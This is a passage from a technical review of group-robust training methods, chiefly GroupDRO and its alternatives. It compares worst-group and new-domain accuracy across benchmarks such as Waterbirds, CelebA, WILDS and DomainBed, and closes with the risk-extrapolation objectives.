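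Even with good groups, GroupDRO may not be necessary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares it with several ways of balancing the data. Group subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Group reweighting is the fixed upweighting from the previous section. Class reweighting draws every class equally often, so it needs no group labels for training.

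They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each five times and chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
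| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

CivilComments is the collection of online comments from the toxicity example. GroupDRO had the highest average, but its lead over group subsampling was only 1.7 points and came entirely from MultiNLI and CelebA. The differences between the three group-based methods were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

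Subsampling did this with very little data. On Waterbirds it keeps 56 photographs from each of the four groups, or 224 out of 4,795. A pass through the data took about 5 minutes, against 39 for GroupDRO. Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for GroupDRO and 12 for group reweighting. Unlike reweighting, subsampling still has an effect when a network fits all its training data.

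Another approach keeps all the data and corrects only the end of the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction.
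3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample it so that every group is the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set.

The method relies on ERM having learned the useful features but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. An ERM model with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary photographs reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background rose from 38.4% to 94%. But ERM does not always learn the useful features. Retraining the last layer could not recover good accuracy on an artificial dataset that paired very simple shortcuts with much harder images, and in which the two always agreed during training.

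DFR came within 1.5 points of GroupDRO's published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and fell 3 points short on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the held-out data, whereas GroupDRO needs them for the whole training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) notes that this kind of repair without additional minority data is possible with spurious correlations but not with distribution shifts in general.

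The balanced set should contain examples that the network has not trained on. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the last layer of the same networks on balanced held-out data and, separately, on balanced training data. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 examples, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with held-out data and 73.8% with training data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387, the difference was only 1.8 points.

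GroupDRO still has a clear advantage on MultiNLI, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest a reason. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the task and the model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling the groups would discard about 96% of the pairs to remove this mild correlation, whereas GroupDRO can reduce the model's reliance on negation words without discarding data. A team with a similar problem and a fully annotated training set should therefore try GroupDRO. Where a shortcut works for most of the data, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, subsampling or DFR is the better first attempt because it takes less compute.

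### Training without group labels

If nobody has labelled the groups in the training data, the examples that a model gets wrong can stand in for them. Liu and colleagues call their version Just Train Twice (JTT):

1. Train a model with ERM and stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a new model from the start, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

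The new model minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Early stopping matters because a model that trains for too long makes few mistakes, which leaves few examples to upweight.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, it is the average of the two highest losses. In general, for $n$ examples with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the objective is

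$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss of any group. It is therefore a ceiling for groups that nobody has identified. Liu and colleagues compared the worst-group test accuracy of both methods with that of ERM and GroupDRO:

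| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CVaR's upper bound is often too pessimistic to be useful. With $\alpha = 1/6$, its uncertainty set contains every reweighting up to sixfold, the same set that led to the colour rule being selected in Colored MNIST. The worst fraction can include hard or mislabelled examples from any group, and it changes as the model learns. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in CVaR's worst fraction moved between 1% and 10% during training. Liu and colleagues tested whether this instability matters by updating JTT's error set during training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% with updates every 10.

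JTT's advantage over ERM is less certain than the table suggests. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, JTT averaged 74.1% across the same four datasets and ERM averaged 73.5%. The gap was smaller mostly because ERM did better, reaching 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%.

A third option is to infer the missing group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts groups, then runs GroupDRO on the predicted groups. XRM infers groups without any group labels, and GroupDRO can also use those groups.

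ProME, from August 2026, combines inferred groups with last-layer retraining. It has five steps:

1. Train a network briefly with ERM and compute a prototype for each class, which is the average of its examples' internal features.
2. Give each training example a margin, its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other's.
3. Split the training data at the median margin. Examples that conflict with the shortcut should fall mostly in the lower half.
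4. Continue training with penalties for differences between the halves, and save several versions of the network.
5. Retrain the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data, and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

Wang and colleagues compared their worst-group accuracy with published results:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
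|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and model selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| JTT | Model selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 79.0% |
| SSA | Validation data, for fitting and selection | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% | 82.9% |
| DFR | Validation data, for fitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| ProME | Validation data, for fitting and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |

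Most of ProME's lead comes from CivilComments, and the methods did not all run under the same conditions. The inferred halves may also matter less than the final step of retraining the last layer. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs conflict with the shortcut, so they could make up at most 10% of the lower half. Four variants of the training procedure differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy before Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer, and by 1.25 points afterwards. The variant without the penalties scored slightly higher than the standard one, but the difference was well within the noise.

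### Choosing a model without group labels

Most methods that avoid group labels in training still need them for model selection. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. GroupDRO also needs group labels for model selection. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, selecting models by average accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points across the four datasets.

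The labelled validation set can be small. JTT did as well on Waterbirds with 119 validation photographs as with the full set, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% when Liu and colleagues halved that number.

A team with no group labels can select the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class the model predicts worst. Yang and colleagues tested this on six datasets against an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Compared with that rule, selecting by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and selecting by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. The largest drop from worst-class selection was 5.0 points, on CelebA.

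This works best when the neglected group belongs to a rare class. Blond men are a small part of CelebA, but only 15% of the photographs show blond hair, so errors on blond men lower the accuracy for that class. The rule can fail when the classes are balanced. In the scanner example, the model that looks only at the scanner has 90% accuracy on both diagnoses, so it would rank above a model that scores 85% in all four groups.

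Some training methods can also work with classes in place of groups. Yang and colleagues compared methods across 12 datasets without using group labels for training or model selection, and found an average worst-group accuracy of 66.2% for DFR, 64.5% for GroupDRO, 60.1% for JTT, 59.9% for ERM and 57.8% for CVaR. Rebalancing only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points where class imbalance dominated and by 8.1 points where spurious correlations did. It brought no gain under attribute imbalance, because balancing the classes does not make a rare attribute more common within them.

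### Groups that change during language-model training

In some applications the groups are based on the model's performance. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 14,000 maths problems. In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. The standard method, GRPO, gives every problem equal weight, so much of the training goes to problems the model can already solve.

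Prompt-GDRO sorts problems by difficulty. For each problem, it keeps a running estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. Problems with estimates below 10% go into one bin, those from 10% to 20% into the next, and so on. A problem changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, which stops it from jumping back and forth. Prompt-GDRO then gives more weight to bins with a high recent average loss.

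Early in training, the extra weight went more to problems that the model could already solve some of the time than to the hardest ones. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the average for the same problem, so if all the attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns almost nothing from them, whatever the problem's weight.

Panaganti and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on separate benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run:

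| Model size | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 9.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 9.0% |

In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. A version of GroupDRO with class-based groups reached 37.7%.

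Prompt-GDRO addresses subpopulation shift because it reweights easy and hard problems within the training set. Its groups change as the model improves, so the bin for problems solved about half the time, for example, comes to contain different problems. GroupDRO's usual guarantee requires fixed groups and does not carry over, so the benchmark gains are an experimental result.

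## What happens when GroupDRO meets unseen environments

Researchers also use GroupDRO when the test data come from a hospital, camera or region that contributed no training data. The algorithm stays the same, but each training domain becomes a group. For the tumour detector, GroupDRO minimises the loss at whichever of the three training hospitals has the highest loss, and researchers then measure accuracy at a new hospital. Koh and colleagues tested this use "for completeness", since the method was meant for groups already seen in training. The practice has continued in papers such as *Face4FairShifts* (2025), which includes GroupDRO in tests on three collections of face images, leaving out one domain at a time.

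A model that does well at every training hospital may depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them, so it might also do well at a new one. No theorem guarantees this without further assumptions. In experiments, GroupDRO has usually matched or underperformed ERM on new domains, with a few small gains.

### Accuracy on new domains

Koh and colleagues compared GroupDRO with ERM on all ten WILDS datasets. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

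| Dataset | New at test time | Measure | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Nothing | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular structures | Average precision | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
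| GlobalWheat | Fields and seasons | Average accuracy over domains | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| FMoW | Years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
| PovertyMap | Countries | Worst correlation, urban or rural | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Amazon | Reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150 | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

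GroupDRO clearly helped only on CivilComments, the one dataset here without new domains. Even there, the 14-point gain closed less than half of the gap between ERM's worst-group accuracy and its average accuracy of 92.2%.

GroupDRO scored lower than ERM on all of the next five datasets, which test only domain generalisation. The differences on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA are much larger than the variation between runs, but the 1.9-point difference on Camelyon17 is well within it. The last four datasets combine domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. GroupDRO did not beat ERM on any of them, though only the drop on Py150 clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

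GroupDRO is not unusual in failing to beat ERM on datasets with new domains, since methods intended for changing domains did little better. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. It beat ERM on only one of these datasets, iWildCam, where it scored 32.8. IRM penalises features whose best linear classifier differs between domains, and it scored below ERM on every dataset with new domains where Koh and colleagues tried it.

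Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared nine methods on seven image datasets using their testbed, DomainBed. They left out one domain at a time, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times. They chose the settings using either held-out images from the training domains or, as a reference, images from the left-out domain, which a real team would not have. The table shows accuracy on the left-out domains.

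| Dataset | ERM, settings chosen on training domains | GroupDRO, settings chosen on training domains | ERM, settings chosen on test domain | GroupDRO, settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 67.7% |
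| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 33.7% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 68.4% |

With settings chosen on the training domains, GroupDRO's average was 1.5 points below ERM's, and most of that difference came from DomainNet. Without DomainNet, the averages would be 70.9% for GroupDRO and 71.3% for ERM. No method in the study beat ERM's average by more than one point.

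Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern on four datasets with diversity shift, where the test images have features absent from training. GroupDRO averaged 68.9% and ERM 70.5%. Almost all the difference came from Terra Incognita, a collection of animal photographs from four camera locations, on which GroupDRO scored 36.8% and ERM 42.6%.

Yet in DomainBed the two methods were only 0.2 points apart on Terra Incognita. Ye and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50, and a different search range for GroupDRO's step size. Within DomainBed, the gap grew to 3.7 points when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on a left-out training domain. A large loss in one study may therefore be due as much to the training set-up as to the new domain.

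### When the link between attribute and label changes

Ye and colleagues also tested three datasets with correlation shift, where familiar features relate to the label in a new way. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 29.9% ± 0.9 | 32.5% ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 87.2% ± 0.6 | 87.5% ± 1.1 |
| NICO | 72.1% ± 1.6 | 71.0% ± 0.4 |
| Average | 63.1% | 63.7% |

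GroupDRO's average is 0.6 points higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO alone, its average is 0.4 points lower. GroupDRO scored 32.5% on Colored MNIST, where guessing would score 50% and IRM reached 60.2%.

Ye and colleagues don't say which groups they used, but they adapted DomainBed's code, which treats each domain as a group, and their Colored MNIST result fits this reading. If the groups were the two training environments, GroupDRO should favour the colour rule, which scores 10% at test. With colour-label groups, it should favour the shape rule, which scores 75%. GroupDRO scored 32.5%, much closer to what environment groups would produce. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings using data like the test data, which would tend to push the score above 10%.

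CelebA gives a rough idea of how much the choice of groups matters. Ye and colleagues built two training environments in which most blond people are women and most others are men, a pattern that holds for 96.2% of the images in one and 92.4% in the other. The test environment has equal numbers from all four combinations of hair colour and gender, so the pattern holds for only 50%. Because all four combinations occur in training, a mixture of them can match the test environment, but no mixture of the two training environments can.

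Yang and colleagues trained GroupDRO on those four combinations and also reported accuracy on balanced test data. ERM scored almost the same in both studies, but GroupDRO did not:

| Groups used by GroupDRO | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments (Ye and colleagues, probably) | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Hair colour and gender (Yang and colleagues) | 86.9% | 92.6% |

The studies used different training images and networks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the difference between gains of 5.7 and 0.3 points fits the theory. A team that suspects a spurious attribute should group by label and attribute if it has the annotations, even if its data are already sorted by environment.

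### When attributes or combinations are missing

Three of the 12 datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, have test groups with no training examples. NICO++ lacks some combinations of object and context in training, Living17 has new animal subclasses at test time, and ImageNetBG tests familiar objects with altered backgrounds.

In the benchmark's main experiments, the algorithms don't receive attribute labels, so GroupDRO uses the classes as groups. An appendix repeats the experiments with attribute labels for the datasets that have them.

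| Dataset | ERM, labels withheld | GroupDRO, labels withheld | ERM, labels available | GroupDRO, labels available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 31.1% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Living17 | 27.7% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 69.6% |

Of the three datasets, only NICO++ has attribute labels, so it is the only test of GroupDRO with label-attribute groups. GroupDRO leads there by 0.2 points, much less than the variation of about 2 points between runs. On ImageNetBG and Living17, GroupDRO can only use classes as groups in either setting. The Living17 figures are also average accuracies. On Living17's worst class, with attribute labels nominally available, ERM scored 8.7% and GroupDRO 9.7%.

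Labels helped GroupDRO elsewhere. On the nine datasets without missing groups, the average score with labels was 66.3% for ERM and 76.9% for GroupDRO. On the three with missing groups, it was 48.9% for ERM and 47.7% for GroupDRO. (Most of these scores are worst-group accuracies, but a few, like Living17's, are not.)

Yang and colleagues also balanced the data while training either the network's internal representation or its final classifier. On the datasets with missing groups, each change lowered accuracy by 0.4 points compared with ERM.

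### Why GroupDRO can do worse than ERM

The scores above are measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly conjecture, because these studies didn't test the possible causes separately.

GroupDRO has no guarantee for new hospitals, so a team has no reason to count on a gain there. But this doesn't explain why GroupDRO should score lower than ERM, which has no such guarantee either.

Koh and colleagues' detailed results for iWildCam suggest that much of the loss arises before the model is applied to a new camera. The task is to identify the animal species in a photograph, or recognise that there is no animal. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

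| Measure | ERM, familiar cameras | GroupDRO, familiar cameras | ERM, new cameras | GroupDRO, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Average accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

GroupDRO's macro F1 was already 9.5 points below ERM's on new photographs from the training cameras. It fell less than ERM's on new cameras, by 13.6 points compared with 16.0. GroupDRO seems to have learned to recognise species less well, which suggests a problem in training.

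GroupDRO may put too much weight on domains with unreliable labels. Some ecologists label a whole burst of photographs with one species, even if the animal has left some of the frames, while others label each frame separately. A camera with many mislabelled empty frames would keep a high loss however long the model trained, so its weight would keep growing.

The formula for GroupDRO's weights shows how large this effect could be. Koh and colleagues trained for 12 passes through 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, so each camera would be drawn about 6,400 times. With their step size of 0.01, if one camera's loss stayed just 0.1 above another's, its weight would end up about 600 times as large. Nobody has reported the actual weights, and early stopping would have limited the effect.

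Data on police stops in New York are a clearer example of groups that extra weight may not help. Koh and colleagues studied the dataset but left it out of WILDS. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did worse for some racial groups and locations, and training specifically on those groups did not close the gaps. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

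A domain can also be hard without being noisy. DomainNet's domains range from photographs to infographics and quick drawings. If GroupDRO gives the drawings the most weight because they have the highest loss, the model may learn less from images that would help with a new style. This could explain the 7.5 points of accuracy GroupDRO loses on DomainNet, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test this explanation.

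Small domains create a different problem. The iWildCam cameras supply between 1 and 8,494 photographs each, with a median of 194. Koh and colleagues' version of GroupDRO draws about 534 photographs from each training camera per pass. It would therefore repeat the only photograph from a one-photograph camera about 534 times, while skipping most of the photographs from a camera with 8,494. Domains in OGB-MolPCBA are even smaller, averaging fewer than four molecules each, with 437,929 molecules spread over 120,084 core structures.

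Equal sampling alone can't explain the iWildCam result, however, because CORAL also sampled the cameras equally and scored slightly above ERM. Small domains may do more harm when the weights depend on the loss. A network can memorise the few examples in a small domain, and their low loss is then a poor measure of how well it handles that domain.

How GroupDRO compares with ERM also depends on the measure. On new iWildCam cameras, GroupDRO's average accuracy was 1.1 points higher than ERM's, a difference within the noise, but its macro F1 was 7.1 points lower. GroupDRO is designed to even out performance across cameras, whereas macro F1 weights species equally. On Camelyon17 and RxRx1, the measure is average accuracy, which GroupDRO is designed to sacrifice when one training domain is harder than the rest.

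But a mismatch between GroupDRO's objective and the evaluation metric can't be the whole explanation, because GroupDRO brought no gain on FMoW or Amazon, where the metrics are closer to its aim. FMoW uses accuracy in the worst region, and Amazon uses accuracy for reviewers near the bottom of the accuracy range.

Poor tuning may have contributed as well. Koh and colleagues generally trained GroupDRO with the settings they had chosen for ERM, and they left its step size at the default. For iWildCam, they relied on early stopping rather than an L2 penalty, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that GroupDRO often needs strong regularisation to work.

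Ye and colleagues tuned GroupDRO's step size, but the range they list runs from 0.1 to 10, well above the default of 0.01. Steps that large could have made GroupDRO train almost entirely on the hardest domain, which might explain its poor result on Terra Incognita.

### When GroupDRO helps on a new domain

GroupDRO has occasionally beaten ERM on new domains. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Camelyon17, it reached 95.2% and ERM 94.7%, a difference larger than the standard errors of 0.2 and 0.1. The gain was not specific to GroupDRO, since 10 of the 15 alternatives to ERM also beat ERM by more than its standard error.

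ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 depends much more on the set-up. It was 70.3% in Koh and colleagues' experiments and 94.7% in Ye and colleagues', who started from a network pretrained on other photographs. For a team with a new hospital, trying a pretrained network is likely to help more than switching from ERM to GroupDRO.

GroupDRO also compares better with ERM in DomainBed when the settings are chosen on images from the test domain. It was then ahead on four of the seven datasets and level on one. Most of the leads were small, but the 2.7-point lead on Colored MNIST is well outside the standard errors. This suggests that GroupDRO can sometimes produce a better model for a new domain, even if choosing settings on data from the training domains doesn't find that model.

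Suppose that ERM errs on 5% of patches at two training hospitals and 25% at a third, while GroupDRO errs on 10%, 10% and 12%. Compared with ERM, GroupDRO should roughly halve the error at a new hospital that stains its slides like the third, but roughly double it at one that resembles either of the first two. GroupDRO is a reasonable bet when a team expects new domains to resemble its hardest training domain, and when that domain is hard for reasons that more training can fix.

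### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

GroupDRO remains competitive when it has seen all the groups in training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods for adapting large pretrained models to tabular data. On five benchmarks, GroupDRO with the true groups averaged 71.8% worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method averaged 73.7% with the true groups and 72.6% with estimated groups.

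Larger differences appear when the data inside a familiar group change. Jo and colleagues changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the methods they compared. PDE had slightly outperformed their own method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* reports that, in its tasks, ERM's worst-group accuracy was close to zero and GroupDRO only partly solved the problem. A variant of GroupDRO that also allows for changes within each group did better. On the "adult" dataset, with a shift related to education, the variant reached 61.3% accuracy in the worst group and 71.5% on average. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 60% when the environments were split as unevenly as 90 to 10.

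*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) covers both familiar groups and new domains. It leaves out GroupDRO but includes a method that balances the classes and JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that an earlier model gets wrong. It also tests generative classifiers, which learn what the inputs of each class look like and then choose the class that makes a new input most probable. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets, accuracy in the worst region in later years for FMoW, and accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17.

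| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 27.5% | 78.3% |
| JTT | 32.9% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 31.8% | 65.8% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% | 58.1% | 26.1% | 78.3% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 61.4% | 35.8% | 90.8% |

Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose settings without group labels, which helps explain the low scores on Waterbirds. Class balancing raised accuracy by 18.4 points on CelebA, where blond hair is rare, but made no difference at the new hospital in Camelyon17, where tumour and healthy patches are equally common. JTT scored 4.3 points above ERM on FMoW but 12.5 points below it on Camelyon17. In this study too, reweighting did not reliably help on new domains.

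The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy on all five datasets. They also used a different type of network from the other methods, so the training objective may not fully explain the result. Li and colleagues argue that generative classifiers do better because a model of the whole input has to learn the core features as well as the shortcuts, whereas an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut fits most of the data.

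## Choosing an objective for unseen environments

No objective can prepare a model for every possible new environment, so a team has to make an assumption about how the new environment will resemble the training environments. The alternatives to GroupDRO differ mainly in that assumption.

| Assumption about the new environment | Method |
|---|---|
| Differences among the training environments continue further in the same direction | Risk extrapolation (V-REx) |
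| Some features keep the same relation to the label | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) |
| Useful features have the same distribution everywhere | Correlation alignment (CORAL) |
| Only the combination of familiar attributes is new | Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) |
| Known parts of the process that generates the data stay fixed | Causal bounds |
| The team can't defend any of these | ERM with better pretraining or more varied data |

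### If differences continue in the same direction

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A cautious team might suppose that the figure could fall further, to 70% or even 10%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* turns this idea into an objective by changing one condition in GroupDRO. GroupDRO guards against an adversary who gives the environments' losses $R_e$ any non-negative weights that sum to one. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) lets each weight fall to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$ below zero:

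$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda} \; \big[\lambda_1 R_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m R_m(\theta)\big], \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m = 1, \quad \text{every } \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

The weights still sum to one, so a negative weight on one environment leaves more than one for the others. The adversary does the most damage by giving $\lambda_{\min}$ to every environment except the worst, and the inner maximum becomes

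$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, this is GroupDRO. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -a$, it equals the worst loss plus $a$ times the gap between the two losses. The colour rule errs on 10% and 20% of the images in the two training environments, and the shape rule errs on 25% in both, so a large enough $a$ reverses GroupDRO's choice:

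| Lowest weight allowed | Objective, colour rule | Objective, shape rule | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GroupDRO) | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| −1 | 30% | 25% | Shape |
| −7 | 90% | 25% | Shape |

At −7, the colour rule's value equals its error in the test environment, which is the combination with weights −7 and 8.

The paper found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the losses:

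$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

If we use error rates as the losses, the colour rule has a total loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a total loss of 0.50 and no variance. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80, although that rule has a higher error rate in both training environments.

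Some of these extrapolations describe data that could not exist. If a kind of image makes up 20% of one environment and 10% of another, weights of −7 and 8 give it a share of −60%. The objective is still well defined because it is a weighted sum of the environments' losses.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 22.3% for GroupDRO and 17.1% for ERM. The best possible score without using colour is 75%. However, some of these scores came from settings tuned on the test data. In the paper's DomainBed experiments, with settings chosen on the training environments, V-REx scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%. The two methods were also within one point of each other on VLCS, PACS and Office-Home.

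V-REx can fail when some environments have noisier labels than others, because it treats error caused by label noise the same as error that a better model could avoid. Suppose the best model errs on 5% of patients at one hospital and 15% at another, where the labels are less reliable. With $\beta$ above 40, V-REx ranks a model that errs on 15% at both hospitals above the best model.

### How hard extrapolation is

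Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that MM-REx reduces to a finite set of cases, as GroupDRO does, even though it allows infinitely many combinations of environments. With $E$ environments and no weight below $-\alpha$, the worst case gives one environment a weight of $1 + (E-1)\alpha$ and each of the others $-\alpha$. With three hospitals and $\alpha = 0.5$, there are three cases to check, each giving one hospital a weight of 2 and the other two −0.5.

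A single choice against a finite list says little about whether extrapolation is harder than mixing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore studied a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks a model, an adversary picks a weighting of the known environments, and the learner suffers the resulting loss. The learner can then retrain before the next round. Its regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

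$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta)$$

Here $f_t$ is the expected loss under the weighting in round $t$. The theory assumes that the set of possible parameters is convex and that each environment's loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. It also ignores sampling error.

If the weights can't be negative, ERM on all the environments so far keeps regret to the order of $\log T$, even against the worst sequence of environments. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth, so ERM's rate is minimax-optimal, provided that no single model is best in every environment and the losses don't curve too sharply.

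Negative weights make the game much harder to solve, because subtracting one convex loss from another can leave a function that isn't convex. For example, $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \theta^2/2$ are both convex and have their only minimum at zero, but weighting them by 2 and −1 and adding gives $1.5\theta^2 - \theta^4$, which falls without limit as $\theta$ grows.

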